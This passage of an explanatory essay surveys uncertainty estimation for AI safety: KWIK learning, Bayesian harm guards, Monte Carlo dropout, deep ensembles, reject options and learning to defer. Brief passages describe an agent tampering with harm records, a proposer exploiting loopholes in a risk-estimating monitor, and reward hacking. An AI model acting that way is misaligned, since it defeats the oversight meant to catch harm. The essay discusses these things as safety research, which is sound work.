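Li and colleagues showed how much this can reduce the number of questions a learner asks, using the example of a bar whose regulars include one troublemaker and one peacemaker. A fight breaks out whenever the troublemaker is there without the peacemaker. With 20 regulars, there are over a million possible groups but only 20 × 19 = 380 ways of assigning the two roles, so the owner can learn to predict fights with at most 379 questions.

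### When the truth is not on the list

The proof assumes realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is on the list from the start. Taylor, the agenda's lead author, objected to this assumption in a 2016 talk that became MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. She said the real universe won't be among the hypotheses, "since your hypotheses need to fit in your head".

Suppose the army wants captured American tanks with Soviet crews labelled "Soviet". None of the four rules mentions crews. After its two questions, the learner has one rule left, which labels all these tanks "US". One more label could have exposed the mistake, but the learner only sees a label when it outputs "don't know", and with one rule left it never does.

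The learner can't detect this problem through its own questions either. Li and colleagues' algorithm concludes that the true rule was not on the list if no rules remain. But when there are only two possible labels, the learner asks only when the remaining rules disagree, so at least one rule survives any answer and the algorithm never reaches that conclusion. Li and colleagues left open what to do when the true rule is not on the list.

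Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relaxed the assumption by allowing the best hypothesis to be only approximately right. They found that learning could then be much slower, even for simple problems. Taylor and colleagues described this as a severe limitation, noting that even when the hypotheses are linear, like those in the road example, the number of labels a person must provide may grow exponentially with the number of features. If the number doubled with each feature, 30 features would require about a billion labels.

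KWIK learning can require many questions even when the true rule is among those the learner considers. Suppose an alarm sounds only if all the switches in some unknown group are on. With 40 switches, a learner that is allowed to make mistakes can guess "no alarm" whenever it is unsure and be wrong at most 41 times. A KWIK learner is not allowed to guess. Li and colleagues showed that it may need on the order of 2²⁰ questions, about a million, because each "no alarm" tells it only that at least one of the switches that were off belongs to the group.

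Noise also increases the number of labels needed. To learn a single probability to within 5 percentage points, with 99% certainty, their method needs about 1,060 labels. Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient KWIK algorithms only for classes far simpler than neural networks, such as small finite sets and linear functions of a few variables.

In KWIK learning, a short list of hypotheses therefore keeps the number of questions low but will probably omit the true one. Making the list long enough to include it may lead the learner to ask about almost everything.

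### Bayesian classifiers and conformal prediction

Taylor and colleagues expected that a Bayesian classifier could detect some ambiguities automatically. In the tank example, it would need a variable L for how much light levels matter to the classification. The training photos do not determine L, so the classifier would be especially uncertain about any photo whose label depends on L. A classifier without L would miss this ambiguity. Taylor and colleagues wrote, "The trick is having the right variables", and thought it quite difficult in practice to choose these variables and to update the probability distribution over the parameters efficiently. They said that Gal and Ghahramani's dropout method had made progress on the overconfidence of neural networks, but that more work was needed to establish when Bayesian classifiers correctly identify the important ambiguities.

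For each new case, *conformal prediction* outputs a set of labels and guarantees that the sets contain the true label at some chosen rate, such as 95%, without needing a prior probability for each hypothesis. It tries each label in turn and measures how unusual the case would be with that label, compared with earlier cases. It keeps every label that doesn't put the case among the most unusual 5%. If the set contains both "Soviet" and "US", the photo is ambiguous and a person should look at it.

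Taylor and colleagues had two objections to conformal prediction. First, it assumes that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of arrival was equally likely. This is only slightly weaker than assuming that they are independent draws from one population. The disguised tanks would break this assumption. Second, a 95% guarantee is not enough when even a single error could be highly undesirable. The 95% is also an average over all cases. If one photo in 20 shows an American tank on a sunny day, the predictor could be wrong about every one of those photos and still meet the guarantee.

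### A grain of truth

Taylor was working on a weaker assumption than realizability. Let Q be the system's prior, the probabilities it gives to the possible ways of labelling all inputs before it sees any data, and let P be an unknown "true" prior. The system should do almost as well on average as if it had known P. This is hopeless if P and Q have nothing to do with each other, so Taylor assumed that Q contains a *grain of truth*:

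Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k for every labelling f

This means that Q gives every labelling at least 1/k of the probability that P gives it, so no event can be more than k times as likely under P as under Q. If k is 100 and the system, using Q, calculates a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance under P is at most one in 10,000. A system can therefore compensate for a flawed prior by making its limit on acceptable risk k times lower.

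Realizability is the special case in which P puts all its weight on one labelling, and the condition then requires Q to give that labelling a weight of at least 1/k. The general version is less strict, because Q doesn't have to single out one correct rule. But nobody can calculate k without knowing P, and a system cautious enough for a k of a billion may never do anything. Taylor described the research as incomplete, but initial results suggested that a system could do fairly well while avoiding catastrophic behaviour in at least some settings, such as learning from labels that arrive one at a time.

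### Planning for the worst plausible theory

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) keeps the Bayesian approach and describes an idealised agent that plans for the worst of the world-models it finds plausible and can defer to a mentor. The designer can make the agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing unprecedented events with a probability as close to 1 as they like, without mathematically defining a bad event. The agent also comes to perform at least as well as the mentor. The proof assumes that the agent's set of models is adequate, and the agent is tractable only when that set is very simple, a limit it shares with KWIK learning.

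In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) used a similar idea to decide whether to allow an action. They compared it to a committee whose members have different theories of the world, all equally compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote could overrule that member, but if the committee always uses the highest estimate of harm, it will never underestimate the true risk.

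Theories differ in plausibility, so the method leaves out those with very little support. It ranks theories by their posterior probability (how likely they are given the data) and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose four theories have posterior probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and the chance that a certain action causes harm is 1%, 2%, 30% and 90% under each respectively. The average risk, weighted by plausibility, is 5.4%. With α = 0.05, the method keeps the first three theories and uses the highest estimate among them, 30%. If the rule is to block anything above 10%, the cautious method would block this action, although its average risk is below the limit.

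The guarantee holds because data produced by the true theory seldom count heavily against it. The chance that the true theory's posterior probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If α is smaller than δ times that prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the list forever, so the highest risk on the list is never below the true risk. Like the KWIK guarantee, this doesn't require the data to come from a fixed population. Bengio and colleagues also proved a bound for data that do come from one, but it only holds after an unspecified amount of data.

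The true theory must still have a prior probability above zero. If that probability is one in a million, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.00000005, which is so low that very far-fetched theories can block an action. If the true theory is not on the list, then even in the easier case of a fixed population, the posterior settles on the theories closest to it, and a bound calculated from them may be lower than the real risk.

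Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game with ten possible actions, in which an unusually high reward sets off an explosion and ends the episode. The agent considered 1,024 theories of how rewards were assigned, and the true one was always among them, which satisfied the guarantee's main assumption. When α was close to 0, as the guarantee requires, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed about as well as averaging the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

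A limit on the risk of each action also does little to control the total risk over a long series of actions. Bengio and colleagues included a version that was given the true theory, which a real agent would not know, and it still had a high death rate with a limit of 10% per action. An agent that takes 25 actions with a 10% risk of death each has a 93% chance of dying.

One part of the paper closely resembles the tank parable. Suppose one theory tracks whether harm occurred and another tracks whether someone recorded harm. As long as the recording works, both predict the same observations, so no amount of data will separate them. If α is small enough, both theories will probably stay on the list. If the theory about actual harm treats tampering with the records as harmful, the agent can then avoid even a first act of tampering without learning which theory is right. This could be very useful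 when asking a person is too slow, but it depends on the right theory being on the list to begin with.

### A predictor that only reports

Bengio's group then proposed a whole system based on this idea, the "Scientist AI" described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would keep many competing explanations of the data, favour the simpler ones, and weigh them all when answering questions. As with averaging several networks, the reason for using many explanations is that a single one can be confidently wrong. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build the system. LawZero was still developing it in September 2026, when it received C$300 million from Canada and Germany, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

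*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives two "semi-formal" arguments for the design, one for the accuracy of its predictions and one for the safety of its outputs. Both rest on the predictor being "honest", meaning that its answers approximate the Bayesian posterior and don't depend on their consequences. According to LawZero's press release about the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), training never rewards the predictor for the real-world consequences of its answers, and a separate safeguard withholds answers it rates as too risky. The press release also claims that, under clearly stated conditions, such training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system.

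Unlike KWIK learning, this addresses the danger of a system that could gain by misreporting its uncertainty. But an honest posterior can still be wrong, because it depends on the predictor's prior, set of models and data. If none of the models allows for Soviet crews in American tanks, the predictor can honestly report near certainty about the wrong label.

Nobody can compute a posterior over all theories of the world, so a neural network would have to estimate it. Bengio and colleagues listed this approximation among their open problems in 2024, because neural networks make errors, especially on inputs designed to fool them. They asked how to stop an agent that proposes actions from learning to find loopholes in the network that estimates the risk.

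## Why did Bayesian deep learning researchers call their work AI safety?

Taylor and her colleagues wanted guarantees about systems far more powerful than those of 2016. Yarin Gal was finishing his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, that same year. It dealt with networks that engineers already used, but Section 1.3 is headed "Model uncertainty and AI safety". Gal connected the two because people were handing control to automated systems in situations that could become life-threatening. He listed medical decisions, drones, self-driving cars, high-frequency trading and critical systems such as nuclear power plants.

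Gal wrote that most other people who used the term "AI safety" concentrated on reinforcement learning. He cited Amodei and colleagues on "reward hacking", in which an agent exploits a flaw in its learning process instead of doing its task. Gal was concerned with a simpler failure, where a model trained on labelled examples gives a wrong output and endangers someone's life. The contrast was less sharp than he made it, because Amodei and colleagues had also discussed a classifier whose wrong diagnosis is so confident that nobody checks it, which is close to Gal's own medical example.

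### From wrong outputs to safer decisions

Gal argues that a model's wrong output does harm when someone acts on it, and that the model tends to be uncertain when its output is wrong. So whoever acts on the output can check the uncertainty first and, if it is high, do something else.

In the medical example, a physician relies on an expert who analyses the patient's records, and the expert relies partly on a system that detects cancer in MRI scans. If a scan is unlike any the system was trained on, the system may make an unreasonable suggestion and bias the expert who is supposed to check it. If the system also reported its uncertainty, the expert would know when it was "essentially guessing at random".

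In a self-driving car, networks process the camera images and pass the results to a higher-level program, which may follow fixed rules such as not steering left when a cyclist is on that side. A mistake by one of the networks can therefore cause a steering error. Gal mentioned a fatal crash in which a driver-assistance system had failed to tell a white trailer from a bright sky. He suggested that a network with high uncertainty in such a case could alert the driver to take over.

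Gal noted that developers of conventional software for critical systems and trading can sometimes prove that a rule-based program behaves as intended before anyone uses it, but he saw no way to do this for machine learning. He proposed treating uncertain outputs as special cases, which the system could pass to a person. Alternatively, a small, fast model could handle most inputs and pass the uncertain ones to a larger, slower model.

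The argument depends most on the claim that models tend to be uncertain when they are wrong. Section 1.3 offers no evidence for this claim, and Gal wrote only that relying on uncertainty "might be key" in some of these settings. Suppose a system misreads 50 of 1,000 scans and is uncertain about 40 of those 50. The expert has a chance to catch the 40, but the other 10 become more dangerous because the system's confidence gives the expert a reason to trust them.

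Researchers had worked out most of this reasoning before they called it AI safety. In 2015, Gal and Ghahramani had already suggested that a post office sorting letters or a nuclear power plant might pass uncertain inputs to a person, but they didn't present this as safety research. Both examples reappear in section 1.3 of Gal's thesis, which he submitted three months after Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He may simply have adopted a newly available term for something he already believed. He also valued uncertainty for reasons he kept separate from safety, such as choosing which examples an expert should label.

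The label caught on. The blog post *Bayesian Deep Learning for Safe AI* draws on papers that Alex Kendall wrote with Gal. In September 2017, a user of the forum LessWrong linked to *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* and described its first chapter as starting a discussion of "practical near term AI safety". The blog tutorial *Uncertainty*, from December 2018, opens by mentioning AI safety first among the subjects in which people talk loosely about uncertainty.

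### Monte Carlo dropout

To get uncertainty estimates from networks that engineers were already using, Gal and Ghahramani turned to dropout, a common training technique. During training, the software switches off a random selection of units for each example, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any particular unit. Once training is over, engineers normally leave all the units on and scale down the weights to compensate. Monte Carlo dropout keeps the random switching going:

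1. Train the network with dropout as usual.
2. Run the new input through the network T times, switching off a fresh random selection of units each time.
3. Average the T outputs to get the prediction.
4. Take the variance of the T outputs and add a constant for noise in the data.

For a network that predicts a quantity, this gives

mean ≈ (ŷ₁ + … + ŷ_T) / T

variance ≈ 1/τ + (ŷ₁² + … + ŷ_T²) / T − mean²

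where ŷ₁ is the output of the first run, and so on, and 1/τ is the variance of the noise. Suppose a network estimates the width of a skin lesion, and five runs give 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 mm. The mean is 5 and the average of the squares is 27, so the runs have a variance of 27 − 25 = 2. If 1/τ is 0.5, the total variance is 2.5, which is a standard deviation of about 1.6 mm. For another lesion, the runs give 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 mm. The mean is again 5, but the standard deviation is only 0.7 mm. The noise term is the same for every lesion, so only the disagreement between runs can mark one as harder to measure than another.

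The explanation for why this should work is Bayesian. Each random selection of units gives a slightly different network, and a layer of 1,000 units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible selections. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout, plus the usual penalty on large weights, brings this collection of networks as close as it can get to the posterior of a statistical model called a deep Gaussian process. Statisticians call this kind of approximation variational inference. Averaging over the runs then approximates averaging over all the functions that are plausible given the data.

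Monte Carlo dropout needs several runs per prediction instead of one, although a computer can do them in parallel. Ten runs were enough for a reasonable estimate. On one dataset, training took 95 seconds with the right settings, or 276 seconds including the search for them, compared with 220 seconds for a specialised Bayesian method. On all ten regression datasets that Gal and Ghahramani tried, Monte Carlo dropout had a better log-likelihood than two specialised methods. Log-likelihood is high when a model gives high probability to what turns out to be true, and it falls sharply when the model makes confident mistakes.

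### Deep ensembles

The main rival came from DeepMind. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed training several ordinary networks and combining their answers:

1. Train each network with a *proper scoring rule*, which is a score that a forecaster can only maximise, on average, by giving the true probabilities. Most classifiers already use one. A network that predicts a quantity has to output a variance σ² as well as a mean μ.
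2. Optionally, also train on slightly altered copies of the examples, with each input shifted by 1% of its range in the direction that most increases the error.
3. Repeat this for M networks (the default is five), each with different random starting weights and the same data in a different order.
4. Average the networks' probabilities, or, for a quantity, average their means and calculate

variance = average of the σ²'s + variance of the μ's

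This resembles the dropout formula, except that the noise term can now differ between inputs. If five networks put the lesion at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 mm and each gives a noise variance of 0.5, the total variance is again 2.5. If the photo is blurred and the networks give the same estimates but a noise variance of 3 each, the total is 5.

Leaving out the noise term can make the predicted ranges much too narrow. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried five networks that each predicted only a single value, and used the disagreement between them as the whole uncertainty. On a dataset of songs and their release years, the ranges that should have contained 80% of the true answers contained only 20%.

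Amodei and colleagues had suggested the bootstrap for this purpose, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made their ensembles worse. A resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the original examples, and neural networks usually benefit from more data. Starting from random weights and shuffling the training examples already made the networks different enough.

An ensemble of M networks needs M times the training and storage of one network, although separate computers can train the networks simultaneously. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, the error rate was 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten, so most of the improvement came from the first five. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained networks only on ImageNet's dog photos and found that adding networks improved the uncertainty estimates for photos of other things. Gal's example of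 the cat on the dog-breed website describes the same problem.

Their paper has much less to do with safety than Gal's thesis. Its link to the subject is a remark in the introduction, citing Amodei and colleagues, that confident mistakes "can be harmful or offensive". They also suggested setting a confidence threshold and passing any input that falls below it to a person or a simpler model. But neither they nor Gal and Ghahramani ran an experiment in which a mistake could have hurt anyone.

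Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also insisted that their method was not Bayesian. They argued that Bayesian averaging gradually settles on the best candidate model and assumes that the true model is among the candidates, an assumption Taylor had also criticised. An ensemble combines its models instead, so it can do better when none of them is true. They added that even exact Bayesian averaging comes with no guarantee when the data change. Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, replied that deep ensembles belong with Bayesian methods. In his view, the Bayesian approach is distinguished by averaging over many models that fit the data, which deep ensembles do approximately.

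### Does the uncertainty shrink with data?

In 2016 Ian Osband, who worked on reinforcement learning, objected that the spread of a network's predictions under dropout reflects risk (aleatoric uncertainty) rather than uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty). Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data arrive, but the spread under dropout need not.

A very small example shows the problem. Suppose a network has a single unit and always predicts the same quantity, w. Dropout switches the unit off 10% of the time, and the output is then 0. If every measurement in the training data is exactly 10, training minimises

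0.9 × (10 − w)² + 0.1 × 10²

and the best w is 10. With dropout left on, the network answers 10 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, which gives a standard deviation of 3. It would be 3 after ten measurements and still 3 after ten million, when there is nothing left to be uncertain about. And if the data were just two measurements, −50 and 50, the best w would be 0 and the spread would vanish.

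Osband and his co-authors later proved a general version in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Copying every example in the dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, so an agent that relies on this distribution can't distinguish seeing something once from seeing it a thousand times. They admitted that the result was "somewhat contrived", but they thought it exposed a real fault in that the dropout rate doesn't depend on the data.

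Gal and Ghahramani may have seen a symptom of this in 2015. They trained a simulated agent to collect red circles and avoid green ones, using a random dropout run to choose each move. After 25 batches of training, it reached a reward that an agent with a standard exploration method took 175 batches to reach. But it seemed to stop improving after about 1,000 batches, which they attributed to its still making random moves. Such moves would be expected if the spread does not shrink with experience.

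The obvious reply is to change the dropout rate. In the example above, a rate of 0.1% would reduce the standard deviation from 3 to about 0.3. Developers usually find the right rate by training the network many times with different ones. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, called this prohibitive for large models and impossible in reinforcement learning. They replaced each on/off switch with a value that varies smoothly between 0 and 1, which lets training adjust the rate along with the weights. They reported better calibration, and an agent could adapt its uncertainty as it saw more data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues took the objection as a reason to see dropout as an ensemble instead, since any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the data.

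Learned dropout rates address the complaint about fixed rates, but the approximation has other faults. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, acknowledged that variational inference can severely underestimate a model's uncertainty, because it strongly penalises an approximation that includes implausible functions but hardly penalises one that leaves out plausible ones. To correct this, they proposed a different measure of how close the approximation is to the posterior. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) still says that dropout doesn't explore the possible weights well enough to represent the posterior, and warns of failures, especially far from the training data.

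Both faults matter for Gal's safety argument. If a hospital buys a new scanner and retrains its system on thousands of the new scans, the system should stop warning about them, but with a fixed dropout rate it might not. Staff may then learn to ignore the warnings. Underestimated uncertainty is worse, because the system gives no warning.

### Safety as an engineer defines it

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, had connected uncertainty with safety eight months before Gal submitted his thesis. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, noted that few people had tried to define safety precisely across all fields. He adopted a definition from the engineering literature: "Safety is the reduction or minimization of risk and uncertainty of harmful events." An outcome is harmful only if its cost to people exceeds some threshold. Risk, a word Osband used differently, is the expected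 cost when the probabilities are known. Varshney used "epistemic uncertainty" only for cases where the probabilities are unknown or partly known.

Some decision theorists share the Bayesian view that probabilities can express all uncertainty. Varshney instead distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. By his standard, the spread of predictions from Monte Carlo dropout is partly risk, because it comes from a known distribution over networks.

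Standard machine learning minimises the average error on the training examples. Varshney argued that this deals with risk but not with uncertainty, for three reasons. The training data may come from the wrong population. Even if they come from the right one, they may contain no examples of rare cases, so the model's answers there depend entirely on its built-in assumptions. And when a model makes only a few decisions, its actual error rate may be much higher than its average. For example, a diagnostic model with an average error rate of 5% that sees 20 patients has about a 7.5% chance of misdiagnosing three or more, or at least 15% of them.

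Varshney then divided applications into two types. Type A includes medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, where mistakes do serious harm, data are often unrepresentative and systems make few predictions. Type B includes video compression, speech transcription and choosing news stories for a web page, where mistakes do little harm and data are plentiful. Safety matters mainly for Type A, and for these applications he borrowed four strategies from engineering.

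| Strategy | Example from engineering | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Keeping hydrogen out of an airship | Models that people can interpret, without features that don't cause the outcome |
| Safety reserves | A structure that can bear more than its intended load | Models chosen for the worst plausible conditions instead of the average |
| Safe fail | An electrical fuse | The reject option: the model gives no prediction and a person decides |
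| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training and posted warnings | Software that steers users away from mistakes, and open data |

Only the reject option, in which the model declines to decide a case, relies on the model's own confidence. Developers often have the model decline cases close to the boundary between two categories. This makes sense where there are plenty of examples, because the categories really do overlap there. Varshney warned that distance from the boundary is unreliable where there are no examples, because the boundary's position there is little more than a guess. He recommended that a person always examine cases with rare combinations of features.

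*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) described such a case from a project to predict which IBM employees would resign. If the data include one Australian who has gone 17 years without a promotion, and nobody similar, the model has almost no relevant data for predicting whether that person will resign, so the team had such cases inspected manually. The project also used decision rules that people could read, which showed that some of the best predictors came from contracts that bound employees to stay for a fixed period after IBM bought their company, a pattern that would not continue. A model relying on those contracts could have been confident and accurate on all its test data, so an uncertainty estimate might well have missed the problem.

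Varshney and Alemzadeh also pointed out that human intervention takes time. A system that works in milliseconds needs something like a train's dead man's switch, which stops operation in a reasonable way. This is a problem for Gal's trading example, because no person can review an order that fast.

### What each side needed uncertainty for

In Varshney's view, safety depends on what an application can do to people, so he did not count speech transcription or a website that confuses dog breeds as safety problems. Amodei and colleagues nevertheless chose speech recognition to demonstrate progress on distributional shift, because they expected the same pattern of failure in far more powerful systems, such as an agent running an electricity grid. Gal agreed with Varshney about which applications mattered, but he offered a tool for almost any network.

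Gal wanted to measure uncertainty and report it to someone, whereas Varshney's definition of safety requires reducing it. A diagnostic system that flags half of all scans as doubtful does what Gal asked, and a doctor can protect those patients. But under Varshney's definition, the ignorance behind the flags is still a safety problem that someone has to reduce by collecting better data or redesigning the system.

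In their 2016 agendas, Amodei and colleagues wanted statistical assurances about failures, and Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that eventually makes no significant mistakes. Neither Monte Carlo dropout nor deep ensembles came with such a guarantee.

The network in MIRI's tank parable sorted photos by brightness. Taylor and colleagues wanted such a network to flag a photo of a Soviet tank on a cloudy day for human review. Varshney would have wanted a model simple enough for someone to notice the reliance on brightness and remove it. Gal's method would have run the photo through the network many times with different units switched off. But every run uses the same trained weights, and if those weights respond to brightness, the runs could easily all classify the tank as American.

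## When should a model hand a decision to a person?

Gal's proposal to pass uncertain outputs to a person leaves open how uncertain an output has to be. The usual procedure, which medical researchers call *referral*, has four steps:

1. Compute an uncertainty score for each case.
2. Choose a threshold.
3. Where the score is below the threshold, use the model's answer.
4. Pass the remaining cases to a person.

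The share of cases that the model decides is its *coverage*. A strict threshold leaves the model only the cases it is surest about, so it should make few mistakes, but the person has to decide nearly all the cases. A loose threshold saves the person's time but lets more mistakes through.

### From Chow's rule to neural networks

This trade-off is much older than deep learning. C. K. Chow proposed a reject option for character recognition in 1957, and Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for rejecting cases. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains it, the model should abstain when the expected cost of answering is higher than the cost of abstaining. If p is the probability that the model's best answer is right, it should refer the case when

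(1 − p) × cost of a mistake > cost of a referral

If a missed tumour is 100 times as bad as taking up a few minutes of a doctor's time, the model should refer every scan with more than a 1% chance of error. If it is only five times as bad, the limit is 20%. The rule depends on accurate probabilities. With a 1% limit, a model that puts its chance of error at 0.5% on scans where it is really 10% will keep scans that it should refer.

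The rule also needs the two costs. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) used tumour diagnosis to motivate a reject option because misdiagnosis has severe consequences, but those consequences are hard to quantify. According to *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019), this is why El-Yaniv and Wiener dropped explicit costs and studied the trade-off between error and coverage directly.

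Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied this approach to deep networks. They measured performance with a *risk-coverage curve*, which plots the error rate on the cases the model keeps against its coverage, the share of cases it keeps. On ImageNet photos, a standard network had an error rate of 24.5% at 96% coverage, 14.8% at 77%, 4.7% at 49%, and 1.6% at 26%. A user who needs an error rate below 2% on the model's answers would therefore have to handle about three in four photos.

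Only the order of the scores matters for this curve. If a network is overconfident about every photo but still gives its wrong answers lower scores than its right ones, a threshold will separate them. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore thought the softmax score might work well enough, despite Gal and Ghahramani's objection to reading it as a probability. They compared it with Monte Carlo dropout. The results were nearly identical on two smaller collections of photos, but on ImageNet, at 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with dropout. This counts against Gal's argument, since handing uncertain cases to a person was one of the main uses he proposed for dropout. But the comparison used dropout in only one layer, and all the photos came from a familiar population, so it doesn't show which score would do better on photos unlike those the network was trained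 on.

Geifman and El-Yaniv also wanted to guarantee a maximum error rate. Their method tests a series of confidence thresholds on labelled examples that were not used in training, and calculates the highest plausible true error rate from the number of mistakes at each threshold. The user picks a target, such as 1% error, and the method finds a threshold that meets it with a probability of, say, 99.9%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories, the network was wrong about 6.5% of the time without a threshold. With a 1% target, it answered 79% of the test photos and got 0.9% of those wrong.

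Such a guarantee takes a lot of data. If the model makes no mistakes on m kept examples, the highest plausible error rate b satisfies

(1 − b)^m = δ

where δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. For b = 1% and δ = 0.1%, m is 688. If the method tries 13 thresholds, as it would with 5,000 examples, it has to divide δ by 13, and m rises to 943. Guaranteeing an error rate of one in a million would take about 7 million examples without a single mistake, even with only one threshold. And the guarantee holds only for new cases from the same population as the labelled examples, so a hospital that buys a new scanner loses it.

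*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) trained the classifier and the reject option together. The user first chooses the coverage, which is the share of cases the network will answer, and training concentrates on those cases. The paper reported consistently better trade-offs between risk and coverage than earlier methods.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a model reads 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. The hospital refers the 200 scans with the highest uncertainty to a doctor, and these include 60 of the errors. The model decides the other 800 and gets 40 wrong, which is 5%. The doctor also gets 5% of the referred scans wrong, which adds 10 mistakes, so the total falls from 100 to 50.

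If the doctor has the same 5% error rate on every scan, she would also make 50 mistakes reading all 1,000 herself. The benefit of referral over her working alone is that she reads 800 fewer scans.

| Situation | Scans the doctor reads | Model's errors on the scans it decides | Doctor's errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No referral | 0 | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 0 | 100 |
| Referral works as planned | 200 | 40 of 800 (5%) | 10 | 50 |
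| After a shift, errors and referrals both double | 400 | 80 of 600 (13%) | 20 | 100 |
| The same shift, but the doctor has time for only 200 scans | 200 | 140 of 800 (17.5%) | 10 | 150 |
| The errors become confident | 200 | 80 of 800 (10%) | 10 | 90 |
| The doctor errs on 30% of referred scans | 200 | 40 of 800 (5%) | 60 | 100 |

In the third row, the hospital has bought a new scanner. The model now makes 200 errors, and its threshold flags 400 scans, which still contain 60% of the errors. The uncertainty estimate has detected the shift, yet the total number of errors and the doctor's workload have both doubled. If she has time for only 200 of the flagged scans, picked at random, the model decides the other 200 and gets 60 of them wrong, which raises the total to 150 errors.

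The fifth row is more worrying. The model still makes 100 errors and flags 200 scans, but the flagged scans now contain only 20 of the errors, no more than a random 200 would. The doctor's queue is as long as before, so nobody has a reason to suspect the procedure has stopped working. To find out, the hospital would have to check some of the scans that the model did not flag.

The last row shows how much the result depends on the doctor's accuracy. The model errs on 60 of the 200 referred scans, or 30%, so referring them reduces errors only if the doctor errs on fewer than 30%. A doctor who is right about 95% of all scans may still do much worse on these, because a scan that is too blurred for the model may also be too blurred for her.

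### Learning to defer

A fixed threshold can't take the doctor's strengths and weaknesses into account. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed *learning to defer*, in which training takes account of the person's likely mistakes as well as the model's. The usual way to train a model with a reject option adds up

(model's loss on the cases it keeps) + (a fixed penalty for each referral)

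where "loss" is a measure of error. Learning to defer replaces the fixed penalty with the person's own loss on each referred case. Madras and colleagues proved that the two approaches are equivalent if the person does equally well on every case.

They illustrated the difference with melanoma, a skin cancer. A model is very inaccurate on melanomas without pigment, so it normally refers possible cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even less accurate on these than the model, it may be better for the model to decide. Suppose the model errs on 30% of such cases and the doctor on 40%, while for some other condition the model errs on 8% and the doctor on 1%. A rule that refers every case where the model's chance of error is above 10% sends the first condition to the doctor and leaves the second to the model, so the less accurate of the two decides in both.

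Madras and colleagues tested the method on patients' health records and on criminal defendants' records, which they used to predict who would reoffend. In one experiment, they simulated an inconsistent decision-maker by randomly reversing 30% of its decisions about defendants younger than the average age. The decision-maker was less accurate overall than the model, but the two together did better than either alone. The model had learned to refer more of the older defendants, whom the decision-maker judged more reliably. A threshold on the model's score alone could not have done this, because it does not take the defendant's age into account.

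These experiments are weak evidence about real courts and hospitals because no person took part in them. The simulated decision-maker was another neural network that had received extra information. For the defendants, this was whether they later committed a violent crime, which partly reveals the answer. The network also made its decisions without seeing the model's prediction. A real judge or doctor may see it, and may become better or worse at deciding once the model handles most of the routine cases.

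### Is the person swayed by the model?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can undermine referral, because a doctor who sees the model's answer to a referred scan may adopt it. In the worked example, the model is wrong on 60 of the 200 referred scans. If the doctor adopts 20 of those wrong answers and errs on 5% of the other 180 scans, she makes 29 mistakes instead of 10.

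In a set of slides titled *Issues Concerning AI Transparency*, Dietterich (2016) said that people are surprisingly willing to trust a system after only a little experience with it. He suggested that they might assume it relies on broad principles when it has really memorised thousands of cases. He also recalled that customers in the 1980s insisted that expert systems, programs built on hand-written rules, be able to explain their conclusions, but that nobody used the explanations. He cited no studies for either claim. He proposed a sensible test of appropriate trust, which is whether people can predict what the system will do, including when it will ask for help.

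There is more evidence about language models, which can express uncertainty in ordinary words. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) cites studies by Zhou and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues which found that users rely on whatever confidence a model expresses. To test whether the wording is a good guide to accuracy, Sadi and colleagues asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one with a key reference removed, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?"

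The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% of their answers to the complete versions. Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedges were only slightly more common in wrong answers to incomplete questions than in wrong answers to complete ones, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

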